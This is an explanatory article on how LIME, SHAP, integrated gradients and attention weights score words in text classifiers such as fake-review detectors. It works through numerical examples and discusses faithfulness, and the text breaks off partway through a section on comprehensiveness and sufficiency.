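# Explaining text classifiers with SHAP and LIME, and whether the explanations reveal real linguistic strategies

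## Text classifiers, detection tasks and word scores

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016, and Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. A text classifier is a model that assigns each text to a class, such as genuine or fake. LIME and SHAP give each word in a text a number meant to measure how much it contributed to the classifier's output. In their general form, both methods feed the model altered versions of the text and record how the output changes, without looking inside the model.

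Researchers often use SHAP and LIME on detection tasks, where a reader cannot simply see the class in the text, such as whether a guest or a paid writer produced a hotel review, whether a news story is invented, or whether a machine wrote an essay. Research on fake reviews now relies mostly on large neural networks, according to *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), and researchers add SHAP, LIME or a related method to highlight the words that mattered. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) applies the same tools to news. People easily turn a list of high-scoring words into a description of how liars or machines write, though this takes several inferences, each of which can fail on its own.

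### Training on labelled texts

Training a classifier requires texts whose class is already known. These are hard to get for fake reviews, because the people who write them keep quiet about it. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, therefore commissioned the fakes. They picked the 20 Chicago-area hotels with the most reviews on the travel site TripAdvisor and paid 400 people a dollar each to write one glowing review. They recruited the writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic review in a customer's voice. For the genuine class, the researchers took five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They dropped very short reviews and those by first-time posters, which were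 more likely to be fake, and chose 400 that were similar in length to the commissioned ones.

In this dataset, "fake" means that a Mechanical Turk worker wrote the review for a dollar, and "genuine" means that it appeared on TripAdvisor under an account that had posted before. Labels in detection research generally record where a text came from, and training uses no other information about honesty.

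The next step turns each text into a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, its features. Logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, explain from the ground up, has one weight for each feature. The model multiplies every feature by its weight and adds the products to a constant b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then converts z into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If 1 stands for "fake", a positive weight pushes the output towards fake and a negative weight towards genuine. A text is usually classified as fake if its probability is above 0.5.

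The training algorithm learns the weights from labelled texts. It starts every weight at zero, then compares the model's probability p for each text with the label y (1 or 0) and changes each weight by η(y − p)xⱼ, where η is a small step size. If one feature counts the word "my", a fake review that contains "my" three times raises that feature's weight, and a genuine review with the same count lowers it.

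Jurafsky and Martin work through the first training step of a classifier of positive and negative film reviews. The review has a positive label and contains three positive words and two negative ones. With a step size of 0.1, the weight for positive words rises from 0 to 0.15. The weight for negative words also rises, to 0.10, because those two words appeared in a review with a positive label. It falls below zero only after further reviews with many negative words and a negative label. If a word occurs by chance in only one class of the training set, its weight can grow very large, so developers usually add a penalty on large weights.

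Developers then test the model on texts it was not trained on. Ott and colleagues split their data by hotel, so every test review was about a hotel that did not appear in the training reviews. Their main classifier was a linear support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, learns one positive or negative weight per feature.

### Words and measurements as features

A feature can be a token, which is a word or part of a word. Ott and colleagues' simplest word-based feature set consists of single words in lower case, and their larger sets add pairs and triples of neighbouring words. In a model of this kind, "luxury" has the same weight in every review, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

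BERT and its descendants also take tokens as input, but process them very differently. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the original English version. Its vocabulary holds 30,000 tokens, so a rarer word such as "Sanitas" splits into "San" and "itas". In a first round of training, on billions of words without class labels, the algorithm picks out 15 per cent of the tokens, replaces most of them with a mask token, and adjusts the model to predict the originals. Twelve layers mix information from the whole text into the representation of each token, so the same word is represented differently in each context. To build a fake-review detector, a developer adds a small classifier on top (often a logistic regression) and trains it on labelled reviews, usually adjusting the layers below slightly as well. Researchers call this second round fine-tuning. The model has about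 100 million parameters, but no single one gives the weight of a word such as "luxury". Researchers therefore can't print out word weights as they can with logistic regression, and use methods such as LIME and SHAP to estimate each word's contribution.

Researchers can instead measure properties of the text that they have chosen beforehand. One such property is pronoun rate, the number of pronouns divided by the number of words. Another is lexical diversity, which in its simplest version is the number of different words divided by the total. Many studies of deception use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words from fixed dictionaries. Ott and colleagues used a version that sorts nearly 4,500 keywords into 80 categories, including pronouns, emotion, money and religion, and they made each category one feature.

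Readable names are a large part of the appeal of measured features, but they can also mislead. LIWC's developers point out that its personal-pronoun score is just a percentage of words, and that the psychological meaning of that percentage is "less clear". The same caution applies to the detector of machine-written peer reviews in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), which has a feature named "absence of personal signals". A high score on that feature is the result of a formula, which may not measure what the name describes.

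Some studies combine the two kinds of input. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) studies DeBERTa, a BERT-type model, as a grader of written work. It trains a random forest (an average over many decision trees) on measured features as a stand-in for DeBERTa, then computes SHAP scores for the forest. The scores therefore describe how the forest uses those features and, as the paper notes, are not weights inside DeBERTa.

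### Local and global, signed and unsigned scores

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one per feature, meant to measure each feature's contribution to the model's output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes global attributions, which depend only on the model, from local ones, which also depend on the particular input. In practice, a global attribution often summarizes local scores over many texts.

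For a linear model both kinds are easy to write down. The natural global score is the weight wⱼ and the natural local score is the product wⱼxⱼ, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) explains. Jurafsky and Martin give a film review that shows the difference, with weights that they made up for the purpose:

| Feature of the review | Value | Weight (global score) | Value × weight (local score) |
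|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| Number of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | +2.93 |

The local scores and the constant of 0.1 add up to 0.83, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. The exclamation mark has a sizeable weight but contributes nothing because the review doesn't contain one.

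The score of +2.93 in the last row depends on what the review is compared with. The review is 66 words and punctuation marks long, and the score compares it with a value of zero, which would be a review one word long. Against a more ordinary review of 100 words and marks, the score for length becomes 0.7 × (4.19 − 4.61), or about −0.29, so the sign flips even though the model and the review are the same. The input that stands for a feature being absent is called the baseline, and every local score of this kind depends on one. For tokens, the baseline is usually a text in which the token has been removed or replaced. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* explains that a positive SHAP-style score means the token raised the log probability of the output compared with that altered text. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count the choice of baseline among the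 assumptions an attribution needs to have a definite meaning, and they want studies to report it.

LIME and SHAP both produce signed local scores. LIME deletes words from the text and fits a small linear model to the classifier's resulting outputs. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME's scores as having a direction and a magnitude. SHAP averages the effect of adding a word over many combinations of the other words. To get a global score, a researcher has to combine local ones, and the method, usually given in a figure caption, can change which words look important. If "I" scores +0.3 in half of the reviews and −0.3 in the other half, its signed scores average zero and it looks unimportant. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 0.3, which makes it look important. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses the signed average to play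 down features with a mixed role and the absolute average to find the most active features.

*φ-Table* (2025) points out that most published global SHAP results use absolute scores, so they rank features by size without showing direction. A chart of the top 20 words made this way does not show which ones pushed the output towards "fake". Researchers sometimes show direction by adding a plot with one dot per text, where the horizontal position gives the signed score and the colour gives the feature's value.

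### From a high score to a writer's strategy

Suppose SHAP gives the word "my" a high score towards "fake" when explaining a fake-review classifier, and someone concludes that people who write fake reviews use "my" to sound like real guests. The full reasoning is as follows.

1. The method gives the feature a high score.
2. So the model relies on the feature: its output depends on it.
3. So the feature is associated with the label: it differs statistically between the fake and the genuine reviews in the data.
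4. So the association holds beyond this dataset, in reviews collected in other ways, from other writers or on other subjects.
5. So writers of that class use the feature as a strategy: they produce it because it serves an end, or because they think it does.

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the model's behaviour. Inferring from a word's score that the model relies on that word assumes that the explanation is faithful. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful. For example, an explanation that treats "my" as a sign of an invented holiday is certainly plausible, but the model may not rely on the word.

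To find out whether "my" is associated with one set of reviews, rather than whether the model relies on it, a researcher can count the word in both sets without using a classifier. Jurafsky and Martin describe regression as a test of whether a feature matters over and above the other features. A plain count ignores those other features, so it can disagree with the model's weight for "my", even about the direction of the association.

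Judging whether a classifier generalizes requires knowing how its data were collected. Ott and colleagues split their data by hotel, which tests whether a classifier works on hotels it wasn't trained on. But every fake review in their test data still came from a Mechanical Turk worker and every genuine one from TripAdvisor, so a classifier could do well by using differences between these two groups of people that have nothing to do with lying.

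Calling a word pattern a strategy implies that the writer had a purpose, which word counts can't show. Ott and colleagues say they are speculating when they suggest that their paid writers used the first person singular to emphasize their own presence and so gain credibility. They may be right, but it is also possible that people who had never seen the hotel made up a trip with a made-up family, and that "my" was a by-product. Siwek and colleagues warn of an "illusion of causality" when people take correlations that a model has learned for causes in the world, and it is a similar mistake to take a by-product for a tactic.

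Drawing conclusions about the model's mechanism, the intermediate computations that turn a text into a probability, requires a separate inference. A score for "my" relates an input to an output. One model could add up first-person words, while another could combine "my" with "husband" and "anniversary" into an internal representation of a family trip, and the two might produce the same score on a given review. Establishing all five steps would not show which of these the model does.

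How much of the argument a person needs depends on what they want the scores for. A developer looking for faults needs reliance (step 2), because a model that relies on an irrelevant word needs repair regardless of how liars write. A psychologist who studies lying needs association, generality and strategy (steps 3 to 5), and could establish them with word counts and experiments, without training a classifier. Someone whose text a detector has labelled deceptive needs to know what the model relied on in that text and whether the association holds for writers like them. A word that separates Mechanical Turk workers from TripAdvisor members is poor evidence against a person who is neither.

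## How LIME, SHAP and gradient methods score words

Any argument from a word's score to a writer's strategy depends on the method used to compute the score. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran four common methods on the same BERT classifier and film-review sentence. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. Methods can disagree like this without any error in the software, because they define a word's contribution differently.

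Suppose someone runs a fake-review classifier on a review that contains "luxury" and "husband". They then remove one or both words, leave the rest of the review unchanged, and record the probability of "fake" each time.

| Words still in the review | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| "luxury" only | 0.70 |
| "husband" only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The simplest score, called leave-one-out, is the drop in probability when one word is removed. It is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 for "luxury" and 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 for "husband". These add up to 0.50, but the two words together raise the probability by only 0.40. The totals differ because the words interact, with "luxury" adding 0.20 on its own and 0.30 when "husband" is also present. Removing either word removes that extra 0.10, so leave-one-out counts it twice. LIME and SHAP give different scores in this example only because they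 divide the 0.10 differently.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on the idea that a simple model can imitate a complicated one near a single input, even if it could not do so everywhere. For a review, "near" means the same review with some words missing. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does:

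1. It deletes words at random. If the review has d different words, the software picks a number between 1 and d, picks that many words, and deletes every occurrence of each. If "good" appears ten times, all ten go. By default it makes 5,000 altered reviews.
2. It runs the classifier on each altered review and records the probability.
3. It gives each altered review a weight π for closeness to the original. If a share t of the different words is missing, π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²), where ν, the kernel width, is 0.25 by default. A review with a quarter of its words missing gets a weight of 0.87. With half missing the weight is 0.50, and with three quarters missing it is 0.14.
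4. It fits a linear model g = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d, where zⱼ is 1 if word j is still in the review and 0 if not. The fit minimizes the sum of π × (classifier's probability − g)² over all the altered reviews, plus a small penalty on large coefficients.
5. It reports the coefficient βⱼ as the score of word j.

Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words in an explanation at K. A selection procedure first picks the K most useful words, and the final fit uses only those. A word missing from a LIME explanation may therefore still have affected the output.

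The weights in step 3 depend only on how many words are missing, so a review without "the" counts as being as close to the original as a review without "not". Many of the altered reviews are also ungrammatical, so the classifier's response to them may reveal little about its response to real ones.

This example applies LIME to "luxury" and "husband" with weights of 1 for the review with both words, 0.5 for each review with one word and 0.25 for the review with neither, and it ignores the penalty. These weights make the arithmetic easy, but the default formula gives a far smaller weight to a text with no words left. A linear model has no term for the interaction, so it can't match all four probabilities and misses each by some gap. For the full review, this gap is e, the classifier's probability minus the linear model's.

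At the best fit, the weighted gaps cancel out over the reviews that contain "luxury", so 1 × e + 0.5 × (gap for "luxury" only) = 0. That makes the gap for "luxury" only −2e. The gap for "husband" only is −2e for the same reason. The weighted gaps also cancel out over all four reviews, which makes the gap for neither word 4e. Together the gaps have to account for the whole interaction:

e + 2e + 2e + 4e = 0.90 − 0.70 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.10, so e ≈ 0.011

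The coefficient of "luxury" is the linear model's value for both words minus its value for "husband" only, or (0.90 − e) − (0.60 + 2e) = 0.30 − 3e ≈ 0.267. The coefficient of "husband" is 0.20 − 3e ≈ 0.167. Each LIME coefficient includes two thirds of the interaction. With equal weights on all four reviews, the coefficients would be 0.25 and 0.15, so the weighting affects the scores even though the classifier stays the same.

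Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME behaves sensibly on some simple models. If a model outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0. For a linear model on scaled word counts, each word's score is roughly 1.36 times the product of its weight and its scaled count. However, these models are simple enough to understand without LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation for a classifier that is strongly non-linear even near the review being explained.

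LIME's best-known text example shows how the method can help a developer find a flaw that held-out accuracy does not reveal. A classifier trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages, but LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

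### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP takes its scores from a method in cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Applied to a review, the method starts with all the words absent, puts them back one at a time, and records how much each one changes the classifier's output. The change depends on which words are already there, so a word's score is its average change over every possible order.

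Two words can be added in two orders. If "luxury" comes first, it adds 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and if it comes second, it adds 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. "Husband" adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. Averaging over both orders gives each word half of the interaction.

The general formula groups together all the orders in which the same words come before word i:

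φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that does not include word i. The review has n words, S has |S| words, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. In the two-word example, it is 1/2 for both possible sets.

In every order, the changes add up to the full distance from the empty text to the complete one. Their averages must do so as well:

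φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = output for the review − output for the baseline

Here 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.90 − 0.50. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) call this property local accuracy and define two others. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's score does not fall. They show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. LIME's scores generally lack local accuracy. In the example, LIME's constant and two coefficients add up to 0.889, while the classifier's output is 0.90.

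The proof takes v(S) as given, so someone still has to decide what the output is "without" a word. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. For text, software usually replaces the missing words with a mask token. For measured features, it fills in values from other texts. It can choose those values with or without taking the remaining features into account, and this choice can decide which of two related features gets the credit. If the model is linear and the features are independent, the Shapley value of feature j is wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ). The same calculation gave a film review's length a negative score when the review was compared with one of ordinary length.

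An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of words. For 20 words that is already more than a million subsets, and Sarpong and Commey regard anything beyond 20 features as generally infeasible. One way out is to average over a random sample of orders. Lundberg and Lee proposed another, KernelSHAP, which follows LIME's procedure with different weights. A text that keeps k of the n words gets the weight

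(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. The weight is infinite for the complete text and for the empty one, so the linear model has to match the classifier exactly on both. With ten words, a text that keeps one word or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a text that keeps five gets about 0.0014, seventy times less. These extremes are informative because a text with one word shows what that word does alone, and a text with one word missing shows what the word does in full context. LIME's weights instead fall steadily as more words disappear.

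For "luxury" and "husband", KernelSHAP fixes the constant at 0.50 and the sum of the scores at 0.40. The words add 0.20 and 0.10 on their own, which leaves 0.10 to distribute. The two single-word reviews have equal weights, so the best fit splits it evenly, and the scores are again 0.25 and 0.15. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* puts LIME and KernelSHAP in one general framework, in which a method fits a simple model to a complicated one on altered inputs. <br>

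| Method | "luxury" | "husband" | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Fall in the probability when only this word goes |
| LIME (weights 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25) | 0.267 | 0.167 | 0.433 | Effect of the word in the best linear imitation of the classifier near the review |
| Shapley | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | Average effect of adding the word, over all orders |

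The leave-one-out score shows whether deleting "luxury" would get a review past the detector. Deleting it lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, so the review still counts as fake. Dividing the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.90 between the two words requires Shapley values. LIME is suited to finding one simple rule that predicts the output after various small edits. If the words did not interact, all three methods would give the same scores.

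### Grouping words in long texts

A 300-word review has far too many subsets to test them all, and a sample covers very few of them. The SHAP software therefore also offers Partition SHAP, which builds a tree by merging neighbouring tokens into small groups, and these into larger ones, until one group covers the whole text. Starting from the top, it divides the total score between the two largest groups, then divides each group's share between its two parts, and continues towards single tokens. With a balanced tree, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of tokens, much more slowly than the number of subsets.

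The results are Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for games where some players act as a bloc. An Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively.

Suppose a classifier raises the probability of "fake" by 0.12 if "my", "husband" and "luxury" are all present, and does nothing otherwise. If the words are added one at a time, the last one gets the whole 0.12. Each word comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.04. If "my" and "husband" are grouped, they must be added consecutively, which rules out the two orders with "luxury" in the middle. "Luxury" comes last in two of the remaining four orders, so it now scores 0.06, while "my" and "husband" score 0.03 each. A tree that grouped "husband" with "luxury" would give the 0.06 to "my" instead.

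A study that reports "SHAP values" for a transformer may thus be reporting Owen values, which depend on how the software grouped the words. In a long text, the software may also reach its query limit before it scores single tokens. It then spreads a group's score evenly over the tokens in that group, so neighbouring words may have identical scores only because the calculation stopped early.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

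LIME and KernelSHAP need only the classifier's outputs. A researcher with access to the model can use gradients instead. BERT represents each token as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The gradient measures how fast the output would rise or fall if each of those numbers increased slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every token.

Write xᵢ for the embedding of token i, and ∂f/∂xᵢ for the gradient of the output f with respect to it. This gradient is itself a list of numbers, and a researcher has to turn it into one score. Bastings and colleagues describe the usual options:

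- The L1 score is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in ∂f/∂xᵢ.
- The L2 score is the square root of the sum of their squares.
- The mean score is their plain average, in which positive and negative numbers can cancel.
- Gradient times input is the sum of each number in xᵢ times the matching number in ∂f/∂xᵢ.

L1 and L2 scores are never negative, so they show how sensitive the output is to a token but not whether the token pushed it towards "fake" or "genuine". Gradient times input has a sign, and for a linear model it equals wⱼxⱼ, the local score from the film-review example.

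All of these describe the slope at a single point, which can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Something similar can happen when a detector is nearly certain. If ten words each suggest a fake, slightly changing one barely affects the probability, so all ten can get small gradients.

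Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the slope along the way from a baseline b to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. In the flat-function example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the full change in the output. A token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. The token scores add up to f(x) − f(b), as Shapley values do.

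Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a series of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the correct total, and advise checking the total and adding points if it is off. Gradient times input is the same calculation with one point and a baseline of zero.

Four probabilities aren't enough to compute a gradient for "luxury" and "husband", because a gradient also depends on outputs between those four points. Suppose the two words could be present to degrees l and h, each from 0 to 1, and the output were 0.50 + 0.20l + 0.10h + 0.10lh. This formula reproduces all four probabilities. At l = h = 1, the slopes are 0.30 for "luxury" and 0.20 for "husband", the same as the leave-one-out scores. Along the line l = h = α, the slope for "luxury" is 0.20 + 0.10α. As α goes from 0 to 1, the slopes average 0.25 for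 "luxury" and 0.15 for "husband", which are the Shapley values.

But integrated gradients and Shapley values sometimes give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients give it a score of 1 and give x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley calculation switches one number at a time from its baseline to its final value and averages over both orders. The output rises only at the second switch, whichever number that is, so each number gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

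They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type with certain desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they supply new sets of conditions that do single out the method. Such a proof helps a researcher who already wants those conditions, but it doesn't show that the straight line is the right comparison for a hotel review. A point halfway between the embeddings of a mask token and "luxury" need not correspond to any word.

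### Attention weights

Transformers such as BERT also compute attention weights, which set how much of each token's information flows into the representation of every other token. Many researchers have used these weights as word scores because they are available for every prediction without extra computation. In 2019 Jain and Wallace objected that attention weights did not match gradient and leave-one-out scores well, and that swapping in different weights did not change predictions as it should if the weights explained them. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that changing the weights alone disrupts a model whose parts were trained together, and that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, review this dispute and mathematically analyse a model with one attention layer. Attention weights are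 never negative, so they can't show which class a word favoured, and they leave out everything the model does afterwards. A token can have a large weight and still contribute nothing if the final layer cancels it. The proof doesn't extend directly to models with many layers, but in those models even more steps follow the weights. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, accept that attention weights do not directly determine the output and cannot be Shapley values, but find them useful as part of a score that also uses gradients.

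### Settings that change the scores

Two studies can use the same method on the same classifier and get different scores, because each method has settings that affect the scores. Researchers often leave these settings at their defaults.

A word's score depends on the baseline or replacement token it is compared with. Sarpong and Commey isolate the effect of the baseline using the function x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give each feature 1/2. From (1, 0), they give the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second changes. For text, the options include deleting the word, replacing it with a mask or unknown-word token, and using a zero or average embedding. In the one-layer model studied by Lopardo and colleagues, a word's LIME score is roughly proportional to the difference between its own contribution and that of the replacement token.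 A word that contributes about as much as the replacement therefore scores close to zero, even if its contribution is large.

Evidence on the best baseline is mixed. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four baselines on a transformer that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. They preferred zeros. The mask token did worst when they removed the top-scoring words or kept only those words, though the differences were small. Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in the data and tested whether methods could find them. For BERT, they mostly got better results with the mask token. A baseline that worked for one model and one test is therefore not a safe default for a fake-review detector.

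A word's score can depend on whether the method explains the classifier's probability or its logit, the number that is converted to a probability. For example, a logistic regression might have a logit of 0 without two particular words and gain 2 for each one present. The probability then goes from 0.50 to 0.88 with one word and 0.98 with both. Each word has a leave-one-out score of 2 on the logit scale, and the words don't interact. But removing either word from the full text lowers the probability by only 0.10, so both look unimportant. The interaction on the probability scale comes entirely from converting the logit.

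Bastings and colleagues found that the choice between explaining the probability and explaining the logit mattered for integrated gradients but made hardly any difference to the other gradient methods. The slope of the probability p is the slope of the logit times p(1 − p). Methods that use the slope at a single point multiply every word's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Integrated gradients combines slopes along a path on which p changes, so some stretches of the path have more influence than others.

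**Sample size and random seed.** LIME and KernelSHAP draw altered texts at random, so a second run with a different seed gives somewhat different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that researchers should not overlook the uncertainty this sampling adds to LIME explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores settle as the number of altered texts grows. The number their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of different words, but this is a worst-case guarantee, and real scores may settle much sooner. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME got clearly better at finding planted shortcuts when the number of altered texts rose from 100 to 1,000, but improved little more at 3,000.

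*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) reports noticeable variation between KernelSHAP runs on a small BERT-type sentiment classifier. This is weak evidence, since the paper gives no figures for the size of the variation. A researcher can measure it by repeating the calculation with several seeds and reporting the spread.

LIME's scores depend on its kernel width, the ν in its weights, however many samples it uses. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the score of the word "came" in one text against the width, and it was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width, so a claim that a word pushes towards "fake" may depend on a default value.

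When a transformer splits a word, each token gets its own score. Aghababaei and colleagues added the scores of the three tokens in "unmotivated" to get one score for the word. This keeps the total correct, but with Shapley values it doesn't give the score the word would have had as a single unit. In the example with "my", "husband" and "luxury", the separate scores of "my" and "husband" add up to 0.08, but the two would score 0.06 as a single token.

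Processing the scores after they are calculated also affects the explanation. For readability, Aghababaei and colleagues set a score to zero if its sign disagreed with the text's overall rating, and they hid scores below the average. In a fake-review detector, the same steps would hide every word that had pushed a "fake" review towards "genuine".

### From local scores to a global ranking

Most global SHAP rankings average absolute scores, because signed scores can cancel out. In a linear model, a feature's score is wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ). These scores add up to zero over the texts used to compute the average, so a signed average would give every feature zero importance.

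The drawback is the loss of direction. Suppose three reviews have pronoun rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and two linear classifiers give pronoun rate opposite weights.

| Weight of pronoun rate | Score at 0.05 | Score at 0.10 | Score at 0.15 | Mean score | Mean absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.067 |
| −2 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.067 |

A high pronoun rate makes the first classifier more likely to label a review fake and the second more likely to label it genuine, but the feature's bar is the same length for both.

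With single words, the average also mixes strength with frequency, because a word absent from a review scores zero there. If "Sanitas" scores 0.40 in 5 reviews out of 1,000, its mean absolute score is 0.002. If "and" scores 0.01 in every review, its mean is five times as high. To show the direction of a word's effect, a researcher can instead report its average signed score over only the reviews that contain it, along with the number of those reviews and the share in which the score was positive.

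## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Attribution methods often disagree about the same text. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation). Someone who wants to know what a detector relied on therefore needs a way to check an explanation against the detector. Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

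### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility. Most tests of faithfulness use only inputs and outputs, so in practice "reasoning process" means how the model's output changes when the text changes.

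It is easy to produce plausible explanations without ensuring that they are faithful. Suppose a developer adds a second model to a fake-review detector and trains it on human judges' sentences to write a one-sentence justification of each result. It will produce sentences like "the review gushes but gives no details" because people write such sentences, but nothing in its training makes them reflect how the detector calculated its result. Jacovi and Goldberg give this kind of system as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness.

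An explanation can also be faithful and look absurd. A linear classifier multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds up the products, so a list of those products is as faithful as an explanation can get. If such a classifier had learned to tell atheist from Christian messages by their headers, the word "Posting" would be near the top of the list. Most people would think the explanation was wrong, but it would be correctly showing a fault in the classifier.

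Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge has no reason to distrust it.

They draw two rules for testing from this. Researchers should not ask people whether an explanation looks right, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Researchers also should not score an explanation against words that people have highlighted as the reasons for the correct answer, because a model may get the answer from other words, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too.

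An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those outputs.

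### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

The usual alternative to human judgement is to change the text and see whether the model responds as the explanation implies. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures of this kind. Write s(x) for the classifier's probability for the class it assigned to text x, and R for the set of words that the explanation picks out:

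comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability falls when the chosen words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when all the other words are removed, so lower is better, despite the name. In the example with "luxury" and "husband", choosing "luxury" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.20. Choosing "husband" gives 0.20 and 0.30, so "luxury" is the better one-word explanation on both measures.

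To test LIME or SHAP this way, a researcher first has to turn the word scores into a set of words. DeYoung and colleagues either took as many of the highest-scoring words as people had marked on average in that dataset, or took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and averaged the results. In a 300-word review, those percentages amount to between three and 150 words.

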